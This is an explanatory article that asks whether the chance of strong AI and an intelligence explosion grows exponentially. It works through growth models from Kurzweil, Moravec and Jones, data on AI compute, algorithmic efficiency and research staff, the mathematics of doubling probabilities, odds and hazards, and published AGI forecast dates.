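# Do the probability of strong AI and an intelligence explosion grow exponentially with knowledge and computing power?

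## The two claims and the kinds of growth they could mean

Strong AI is a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Many authors call it human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a machine that has a mind, but here the term covers only what a system can do. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems improve AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. Writers on the future of AI have often forecast the two events together and called both exponential.

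The forecasts rest on two separate claims. The first is that the probability of building strong AI rises exponentially as research knowledge and computing power grow. The second is that once AI systems do AI research, their capability grows exponentially or faster. The first claim depends on how much knowledge and computing power strong AI requires, and the probability it describes can never exceed 1. The second depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next.

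Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimates the probability that someone will have built AGI by a given year. Davidson calculates it from how long people have been trying, the number of AI researchers, the computing power they have used, and the fact that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020. The calculation does not include what an AGI would do after it is built.

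The claim about capability doesn't require a prior exponential trend, though some versions start from one, such as Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, argued for an intelligence explosion without assuming that technological trends are exponential, or even that AI progress will speed up rather than slow down. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, in IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), left out the time it takes to build the first AGI. They dated the explosion from the day a well-qualified AGI starts work at an AGI laboratory, so their argument would hold even if that day were a thousand years away.

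Strong AI could also arrive without setting off an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which AI systems do all the research, but the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the AI workforce, so progress fades. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input blocks the self-improvement loop.

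The loop doesn't require strong AI either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the turning point at a critical strength of the feedback, whatever the system's level of intelligence. A system that is superb at making training cheaper but mediocre at most other work might be enough. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones doing so. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that even unlimited computing power would bring today's designs to human level in fields that lack a clean test for whether an answer is good. The two claims are therefore logically independent, but they can affect each other in practice, because an AI system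 that speeds up research makes strong AI arrive sooner.

Authors also disagree about how much acceleration counts as an "explosion". Chan and colleagues use the word when years of advances take months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. People use "singularity" even more loosely. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, they have applied it to exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic progress. Two experts who give very different odds of an explosion may therefore be thinking of different events.

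### The quantities that grow

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into AI. Developers use it to train models, to run them, and to do experiments for developing new ones, and these three uses can grow at different rates. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a fixed level of performance requires less compute. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training time needed to match its performance at predicting text by a factor of 700, so by this measure algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold.

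Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A training run with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. This calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some evidence suggests otherwise. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that better training methods raise efficiency 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest.

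An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more compute yields 0.5% more of some result, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 as compute grows, a developer has to quadruple compute to double the result.

### Telling kinds of growth apart by the doubling time

Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. A laboratory that starts with 100 chips and adds 100 a year reaches 200 after one year, needs two more years to reach 400, and another four to reach 800. Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. If the laboratory doubles its stock every year, it reaches 800 chips after three years instead of seven.

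"Geometric" growth is the same kind of growth counted in steps. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 is geometric, and the smooth curve through those points is exponential. Neither word implies speed. Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing in 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gave the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, and its owner never experiences a wealth explosion. (It doubles about every 70 years.)

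Growth is super-exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues consider a case in which AI does all AI research. The first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

If that pattern continued forever, the doublings would take 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, and so on, and the whole infinite series would add up to only about 19 months. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is called singular. Growth can be super-exponential without being singular if the doubling times shrink but add up to no finite total. As Ord notes, probably no one in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. They expect the model to stop matching reality before then, and Chan and colleagues argue that it must,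 because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

That leaves S-shaped growth, which starts like exponential growth and levels off at a ceiling. Its doubling time is nearly constant at first and then lengthens, and once the quantity passes half the ceiling, it never doubles again. A singular curve can level off in the same way. The ceiling may still be very high, and Ord points out that a model of explosive growth could fit a large range of capabilities before it fails.

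### One equation, three outcomes

Most of these cases fit a single equation. Let A stand for capability, or for whatever measure a model uses in its place. Then

**rate of growth of A = k × A^p**

The left side is the amount that A gains per unit of time. The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent p is an elasticity: when A rises by 1%, its rate of growth rises by about p%. (Ord writes r for this exponent, a letter that other authors use for a different number.)

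Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, k × A^(p−1). When p is 1, this rate is constant, so growth is exponential. As A increases, the proportional rate falls if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table sets k = 1 and starts A at 1.

| Growth exponent p | Kind of growth | First three doubling times | A at time 1 | A at time 1.9 |
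|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | faster than linear, slower than exponential | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | 2.25 | 3.8 |
| 1 | exponential | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | singular | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 | 4 | 400 |

For p = 0.5 the solution is A = (1 + t/2)², which keeps rising but is finite at every time t. For p = 1.5 it is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², which grows without limit as t approaches 2 because the bracket shrinks to zero.

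The curves stay close together at first. At time 0.5 the values for p = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, a spread that ordinary measurement error could hide. By time 1.9 the largest value is more than a hundred times the smallest. It is therefore hard to estimate p from the early part of a noisy record, and the AI record is both short and noisy.

The exponent p determines the shape of the curve but not how long the growth takes. With k at 0.01 a year, the singular case in the table takes 200 years to become infinite. If AI assistance multiplied k by ten and left p unchanged, the curve would keep its shape, but the world would get a decade of progress every year. Ord thinks this alone could be dangerously fast.

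The equation also assumes, for convenience, that p is the same at every level of A. But Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates because AI is good at improving one part of the work, then stalls when little improvement to that part remains possible. For example, code that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

### Growth over time and growth with an input

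"Exponential" can describe how a result changes over time or how it changes as an input increases. A result can grow exponentially in the first sense but not the second. Suppose compute doubles every year for ten years, a 1,024-fold increase. A result proportional to compute also grows 1,024-fold. A result proportional to the square root of compute grows 32-fold, so it also grows exponentially over time, doubling every two years, even though each additional unit of compute adds less than the last. A result proportional to the logarithm of compute increases by the same amount with every doubling, so it grows only linearly over time.

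The claim about the chance of strong AI can be read either way. If "rises exponentially as computing power grows" meant that every added unit of compute doubles the chance, ten years of this growth would bring 1,023 doublings, but even a chance of one in a billion can double only 29 times without exceeding 1. The claim makes more sense if it means that the chance doubles at regular intervals of time while compute also doubles at regular intervals.

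Progress can speed up even as each further step takes more effort. Bloom and colleagues, cited in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), found rising research effort alongside falling research productivity in a range of industries. Progress still accelerates if effort, together with shared tools and results, grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty. If models improve faster because companies have bought more chips, the feedback loop may have contributed nothing, so a test of the capability claim has to hold some inputs constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) asks whether AI progress would accelerate with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers.

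The logarithmic case has real examples. Felten's chart on the Princeton CITP blog shows the Elo rating of chess programs, a standard measure of playing strength, rising in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially. A *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis cites a similar result from Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought linear gains in performance. General AI models show the same pattern on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues report that capability on this index has risen roughly with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. The elasticity they derive from Epoch's work implies a gain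 of about 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in effective compute.

But a straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another. Ord explains that an Elo rating is a logarithm. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 120 points roughly doubles the odds. Chess programs have therefore improved linearly in rating and exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent, and it is unclear which description is better. Singular growth depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity reaches infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

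Felten drew a stronger conclusion from chess. If a machine's skill at designing better machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, then intelligence grows like T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. He found this "very plausible" but granted that nobody could know. Chess is weak evidence for it, because a chess program's strength never helped design the next program, and whether the gains look small depends on the scale used to measure them. The capability claim depends on how much more research a better machine gets done, which Elo ratings do not measure.

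## How knowledge and computing power grow, and feed each other

### Kurzweil's loop

Engineers use computers to design better computers, and the best-known argument for exponential growth starts there. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reduced the process to a model with two quantities. V is the power of computing, measured in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power people have to work with:

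**V = c₁ × W**

**rate of growth of W = c₂ × V**

Putting the first equation into the second gives

**rate of growth of W = c₁ × c₂ × W**

This is the equation k × A^p with p equal to 1, so knowledge grows exponentially and computing power grows with it. If c₁ × c₂ is 0.35 a year, both double about every two years for as long as the assumptions hold, even if no people or money are added.

Kurzweil then compared the model with data. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that the doubling time had shrunk. It was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. A plain exponential can't produce that. He therefore added a third quantity, N, for the money that people spend on computation, and assumed that N grows exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion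 to all the computing power in use, which is N × V:

**rate of growth of W = c₁ × c₂ × N × W**

The proportional growth rate of W is c₁ × c₂ × N, which rises exponentially because N does. Suppose W starts with a doubling time of two years and spending doubles every ten years. The doubling time then falls to one year after a decade and to six months after two decades. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential. W grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date.

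He made an algebra error in the 2001 essay. Its final formula simplifies to an exponential of t², under which the growth rate rises only linearly. He gave the correct solution four years later in a book appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*.

Two years before Kurzweil's essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec tried several alternatives to the assumption that V is proportional to W. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power instead of adding to it. For instance, a faster circuit and a better sorting method each speed up a machine by some factor, and the factors multiply. If V rises exponentially with W and computers do all the research, both reach infinity at a finite date. Moravec thought this assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge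 obsolete. But weaker assumptions, including V = W², still gave infinite values at a finite date, and this result disappeared only when he weakened the link to V = W.

Kurzweil's 2005 appendix covers the cases between those two, where any growth exponent above 1 makes growth reach infinity in a finite time. He didn't expect this to happen, since matter and energy are finite, and he thought a double exponential fitted the historical data better. He also called his assumption of proportionality conservative. But the exponent could be below 1. Kurzweil's basic model gives exponential growth because he set the exponent at exactly 1. His data can't confirm that choice, because he had measurements of computing power (V) but none of knowledge (W).

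Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially, despite the common objection that every exponential trend ends. He agreed that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, and expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he counted chips as the fifth technology in a row to sustain the growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected a sixth to take over. He called enough computing power "necessary but not sufficient" for strong AI and thought the software would come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain.

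### Jones's correction

Kurzweil's larger model uses the same equation as Paul Romer's earlier theory of economic growth, with N in place of the number of researchers. In Romer's theory, new ideas arrive in proportion to the number of researchers multiplied by the stock of existing ideas. The equation implies that a steadily growing research force should produce ever faster growth, a prediction economists call a scale effect. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, because the number of researchers had been rising for decades and productivity growth had not risen with it.

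Jones changed Romer's equation to fit the record. In the notation that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses for AI research, his version is

**rate of growth of A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)**

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the pace.

The parameter λ (lambda) describes duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time may make the same discovery or get in each other's way. Doubling the pace of discovery takes twice the effort if λ is 1, and four times the effort if λ is 0.5.

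The parameter β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as people find more of them. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools but also leave fewer easy discoveries to make. When β is 0, the pace of discovery rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, as Romer and Kurzweil assumed. When β is 1, the two effects cancel out, and the pace doesn't depend on the stock of ideas. When β is above 1, a larger stock of ideas slows discovery. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it.

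Now hold research effort fixed. Everything in the equation except A is then constant, and the growth exponent is 1 − β. For any β above 0 that exponent is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. The exact solution is

**A^β = A₀^β + β × δ × R^λ × t**

where A₀ is the starting level and t is time. A^β rises in a straight line, and each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Take a technology that starts out improving at 10% a year. If β is 0, it doubles every 6.9 years. If β is 0.5, the first three doublings take 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years. If β is 1, they take 10, 20 and 40 years.

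Exponential progress is still possible if research effort itself grows exponentially. The growth rate of A is δ × R^λ × A^(−β), and it stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. That gives

**growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R**

If resources are fixed, Kurzweil's model therefore gives exponential growth, while Jones's gives slower growth. If resources grow exponentially, Kurzweil's model gives double exponential growth, while Jones's gives ordinary exponential growth.

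For the economy as a whole, Jones drew a sobering conclusion. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so income per person depends on how many researchers there are, and its growth depends on how fast their number grows. In a later paper, Jones noted that this rate must in the end equal the growth rate of the population. (AI systems that do research would add to R without waiting for anyone to be born, which is why models of an intelligence explosion start from the same equation.)

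Some growth economists prefer a different theory, in which spending a constant share of national income on research is enough to keep productivity growing. They point out that trend productivity growth has not fallen as Jones's version predicts. But because national income grows, a constant share of it also pays for more research every year, so the dispute has limited bearing on whether knowledge grows exponentially by itself.

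### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

Moore's law is a good test of these models because the output grew at a steady exponential rate for decades and economists could count the people who produced it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues counted them in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth, research productivity would be constant. They measured it for computer chips, agriculture and medicine, and also used individual firms' accounts from the Compustat database so that the result would not depend on totals for the whole economy.

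Research effort rose and research productivity fell in these cases. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a press report on the working paper, says research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves it roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues conclude that growth stayed exponential because large increases in effort made up for the falling productivity.

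This is hard to reconcile with the simpler models. Moravec wrote that, before computers helped with research, "an essentially constant number of humans" kept Moore's law going, but the number was not constant. And if Kurzweil's larger equation held with researchers in place of N, 18 times as many researchers should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks, but it stayed near two years.

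The same figures give a rough value for β. Doubling every two years is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35% a year, and research effort grew at about 6.8%, so λ/β is about 5. With no duplicated effort (λ = 1), β is about 0.2. Even a β this small has a large effect over decades. If the industry had frozen its research force in the early 1970s, the formula for fixed effort implies that density would have increased roughly 1,000-fold over the next 43 years, compared with about 3 million-fold under steady two-year doublings.

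Bloom and colleagues treat a given percentage gain as the same amount of progress at any date. This is the right unit for testing a claim about exponential growth, which consists of equal percentage gains, though a critic could object that a recent researcher adds vastly more transistors per chip than one did in 1971. The finding also covers only chip density, whereas Kurzweil tracked computation per dollar, which improves for other reasons too. β could be lower for his broader measure, but it would have to be 0 to support his model.

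### How fast the inputs of AI are growing

The inputs to AI research have grown much faster than the semiconductor workforce ever did. The table lists estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues and in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Where the original gives no doubling time, the one shown is calculated from the annual rate. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text.

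| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4–5× | 5–6 months |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Efficiency of pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
| Efficiency of the whole training process, highest estimate | 10× | 3.6 months |
| Efficiency of running a model at a fixed score | 3.2× | 7 months |
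| Efficiency gains that work equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09× | 8 years |
| Staff at leading laboratories, 2023–2025 | 2–3× | 8–12 months |
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 1.23× | 3.3 years |

Training compute has the longest record. Rahman and Owen reported in 2024 that it was growing by a factor of four to five each year, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that there is little data on the compute used to train models released since then.

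Better chips account for a small part of this growth. In a 2025 paper on the falling price of running AI models, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. If that rate also applies to the chips that train models, the rest of the growth in training compute, about 3.5 times a year, came from larger budgets and longer training runs. In Kurzweil's terms, most of the recent growth has been in N rather than V.

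The figure of 1.3 also counts against the double exponential. The curve Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines implies that computing power per dollar should by now double about every eleven months. At 1.3 times a year, doubling takes more than two and a half years, which is slower than the pace he reported for the 1950s. Gundlach's estimate covers a short period and one kind of hardware, so it isn't enough to establish the long-run trend. But the acceleration Kurzweil described could have continued only if that estimate is far too low.

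Kurzweil expected spending to rise as computing became more useful, and something like that has happened. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But investors fund most of the companies' spending, so its growth depends on what investors expect from AI as well as on current revenue. Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, and forecasters have begun to project slower growth in compute.

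### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree

Algorithmic efficiency is the closest thing AI research has to a measure of accumulated knowledge, but nobody knows its growth rate well. The estimates in the table range from 9% a year to tenfold a year. The two that cover most or all of training are threefold and tenfold a year. Combined with training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year, the lower estimate would raise effective compute about 2,500-fold in three years, and the higher about 90,000-fold.

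The estimates vary partly because researchers have measured different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given skill at predicting text halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). A similar study of image recognition found a halving time of nine months (interval 4 to 25 months). Neither figure includes what developers have since gained from the later stages of training. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the whole process and estimated a 3.5-fold yearly gain, but Ho (2026), with the same aim, estimated a tenfold gain.

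Running costs are a separate quantity. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Their estimate is based on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score. That range includes the effects of cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge. It also includes savings that developers get by spending more compute on training, for example by training a small model, which is cheaper to run, on the answers of a large one.

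Estimates of algorithmic progress are also unreliable because researchers seldom measure it directly. They usually estimate how much a model's performance should have improved from its extra compute, and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Any error in the compute figures therefore causes an error in the efficiency figures, and compute figures for models since 2024 are poor. This method also counts improvements in training data as algorithmic progress. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data.

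The lowest estimate in the table comes from the study in which Gundlach and colleagues found faster gains for large models than for small ones. It raises a harder question than measurement error, which is how much the gains depend on compute. They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run, and only about 2.6 from changes that help equally at any size. This suggests that much of what researchers learned was how to use large amounts of compute well.

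If so, knowledge and compute are not separate inputs that simply multiply. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T:

**C = min(A, T) × T**

Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, they don't raise capability until someone builds more computers. If compute stopped growing, capability would stop at T², however good the algorithms became. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that the real relationship is this severe, and they offer another explanation for the finding. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for other methods and found them. We can't tell the two explanations apart using records from a period when compute was always growing.

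### Research staff and the pace of discovery

Staff counts are more consistent, at least for the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at the frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from late 2022. Many of the new employees were probably in sales or support, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly. The sector as a whole has grown by only about 23% a year. Part of the laboratories' growth therefore probably came from hiring people who already worked on AI elsewhere, which adds more to a company's research effort than to the world's.

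Research effort in AI also includes compute, since researchers test most ideas by training models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other runs. Computing power therefore adds to knowledge through experiments, as well as through the design tools that Kurzweil had in mind. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort as a whole grows threefold a year, because the number of people doing research and the compute for experiments each grow at about that rate.

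They take the same figure for algorithmic efficiency, so λ/β is about 1, compared with about 5 for chip density. By these estimates, AI researchers have had to increase their effort faster for each doubling than chip designers did. If there is no duplicated effort, β is 1, and research effort held constant would produce linear progress. Efficiency that had been tripling every year would then rise about 6.5-fold over the next five years, compared with 243-fold if the tripling continued. This result is as uncertain as the estimate of efficiency growth it uses. If the true rate is tenfold a year, λ/β is about 2, and progress would still slow after research effort stopped growing, but more gently.

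### What researchers say holds them back

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in universities and companies about their own projects. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding, and as a limit on what they chose to work on. They also cited a lack of data more often than a lack of compute as a reason for turning projects down.

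Researchers asked about the field as a whole have emphasized compute. When Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts in 2019 what unlimited compute would do, most predicted that progress would speed up by 50% or more. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which researchers estimated how much faster AI could advance if advanced AI were available to help. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint.

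These answers don't necessarily conflict. A university group may be unable to hire a good engineer even when the largest companies have plenty, so an average across the profession is weak evidence about the few laboratories that train the largest models. The researchers in Forethought's interviews were also imagining a world where skilled labour had become much easier to get.

For those laboratories, spending is probably a better guide than opinion. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research output with respect to that input. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If compute is taken to be the other two thirds, 1% more researchers would produce about 0.33% more research, and 1% more compute about 0.67% more. The rule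 assumes that companies know what their inputs are worth. It also holds only for small changes, so it can't predict what would happen if the supply of research labour grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

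## What it means for a probability to grow exponentially

Compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency can keep doubling for many years, but a probability can't exceed 100%. A 1% chance that doubled every year would reach 64% after six years and would have to reach 128% after seven. If the chance of strong AI rises exponentially as knowledge and computing power grow, either the doubling soon stops or the quantity that doubles is not an ordinary probability.

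Four quantities could be growing. The cumulative probability is the chance that someone has built strong AI by a given date, such as the end of 2035. The hazard is the chance that strong AI arrives in the next year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. The fourth is a forecaster's probability of strong AI by one fixed date, such as 2040, which the forecaster can revise every year.

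Cumulative probability and belief are easy to confuse because people plot both against the year. A cumulative probability curve shows what a forecaster thinks today about many deadlines, while a belief curve shows what the forecaster thought each year about a single deadline.

### Doubling odds and doubling hazards

Suppose the odds that strong AI exists start at 1 to 99 and double every year. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. After six doublings the odds are 64 to 99, which is a probability of 64/163, or 39%. After seven doublings the probability is 56%, and after ten it is 91%. Odds have no upper limit, so they can keep doubling indefinitely while the probability follows an S-shaped curve towards 1.

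Now suppose that the hazard doubles instead, starting at 1% in the first year. The chance that strong AI has still not arrived after five years is the product of five yearly chances of failure:

**0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 = 0.72**

The cumulative probability is therefore 28% after five years. It is 51% after six and 82% after seven.

| Years | If the probability doubles | If the odds double | If the hazard doubles |
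|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% | 28% |
| 6 | 64% | 39% | 51% |
| 7 | 128% (impossible) | 56% | 82% |

In the eighth year the hazard itself would be 128%. Statisticians avoid this problem by treating the hazard as a continuous rate, which can exceed 1. A rate of 1.28 a year, held for one year, gives a 72% chance of arrival in that year. Exponentially growing hazards are common. The adult death rate, for example, doubles roughly every eight years of age.

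The three columns stay close together for the first few years. While the probability is below about 10%, "the probability is growing exponentially" is a fair shorthand for any of them, and a forecaster could hardly tell which one was correct.

The hazard suits the claim about strong AI best because it is plausibly linked to the inputs. If every unit of research had the same small chance of success, and the world did twice as much research each year, the hazard would also double each year. Davidson's estimates for Open Philanthropy start from a similar idea. But the cumulative probability rises even when the hazard is constant, so its rise is no evidence that the hazard is rising. A constant hazard of 5% a year, for example, gives a cumulative probability of 40% after ten years and 64% after twenty.

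If the hazard doubled every year, its starting level would matter surprisingly little. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% would delay the point at which the cumulative probability passes 50% from the sixth year to the tenth. With a constant hazard, the same tenfold difference would move that point from about 69 years away to about 693. So people who all expect yearly doubling could disagree greatly about the chance of strong AI next year and still agree closely on when to expect it.

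### Belief about a fixed date

None of this allows a forecaster to expect their own belief in "strong AI by 2040" to rise. If they were sure that they would give it 60% next year, they would already have the reasons for 60%, and should say 60% now. Where next year's belief is uncertain, the rule applies to its average:

**belief today = average of next year's possible beliefs, weighted by their chances**

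A forecaster might put the probability at 40% today and see a one-in-four chance of news that would raise it to 70%. The other three times in four, the lack of such news would lower it to 30%. The weighted average is 17.5% plus 22.5%, which equals the current 40%. If the average were different, the forecaster's beliefs would contradict each other.

The rule strictly limits exponential growth. A consistent forecaster who starts at 1% can give at most a 1-in-64 chance of being at 64% six years later, because a higher chance would by itself push the average of their possible future estimates above 1%. The estimate can still double every year for six years, but only through a run of surprises the forecaster thought unlikely.

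Expected growth in compute is therefore no reason to raise the probability of strong AI each year. If a forecaster expects training compute to grow fourfold a year, today's estimate already accounts for that growth and for how much compute the forecaster thinks strong AI might require. The forecaster should change the estimate if compute grows tenfold instead, or if a model turns out much better than its compute suggested.

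The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example of such a surprise. The institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, so a doubling by December would not have been surprising. But on 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR added a model that had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

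A year without strong AI is also evidence, and it lowers the belief if nothing else changes. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster puts the hazard at 5% for each of the 14 years to the end of 2040, which implies a 51% chance of strong AI by then. If 2027 passes without it, 13 years remain and the chance falls to 49%. The average belief expected at the end of 2027 is still 51%, because there was also a 5% chance that strong AI would arrive that year and raise the belief to 100%. A consistent forecaster can therefore expect the belief to fall slightly in most years, since the small chance of a large rise balances the likely falls.

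How much a year without strong AI matters depends on the hazard the forecaster had assumed for that year. If the hazard starts at 1% and doubles every year, the chance of strong AI by the end of the seventh year is 82.4% at the start and 82.2% after a first year without it. After six such years, the chance has fallen to 64%. Someone who believes in a steeply rising hazard therefore learns almost nothing from the early years, and can hold the belief for a long time before the absence of strong AI counts against it.

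Most published forecasts give a median date, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. If the hazard is constant, this date stays the same number of years away, so it moves one year later for every year that passes. If the median date does not change, forecasters have therefore become somewhat more optimistic about the pace.

### The record of published forecasts

The longest record comes from the research project AI Impacts, which has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks about high-level machine intelligence, which the AI Impacts wiki defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately about full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

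Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions about general AI with different requirements. *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* is about a "weakly general" AI. It requires a single system that handles many problems, rather than a bundle of specialised ones, and a credible statement by the developers can be enough to settle the question. The other question is about the "first general AI system". According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, that system has to pass tests of knowledge, coding and robotics, as well as a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. The robotics requirement goes beyond strong AI, which needs only cognitive ability.

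| Forecast | When people made it | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | 2016 | 2061 |
| | 2022 | 2059 |
| | 2023 | 2047 |
| | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2022 | 2164 |
| | 2023 | 2116 |
| | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | by February 2025 | April 2030 |
| | October 2025 | June 2033 |
| | February 2026 | April 2033 |
| | autumn 2026 | November 2030 |

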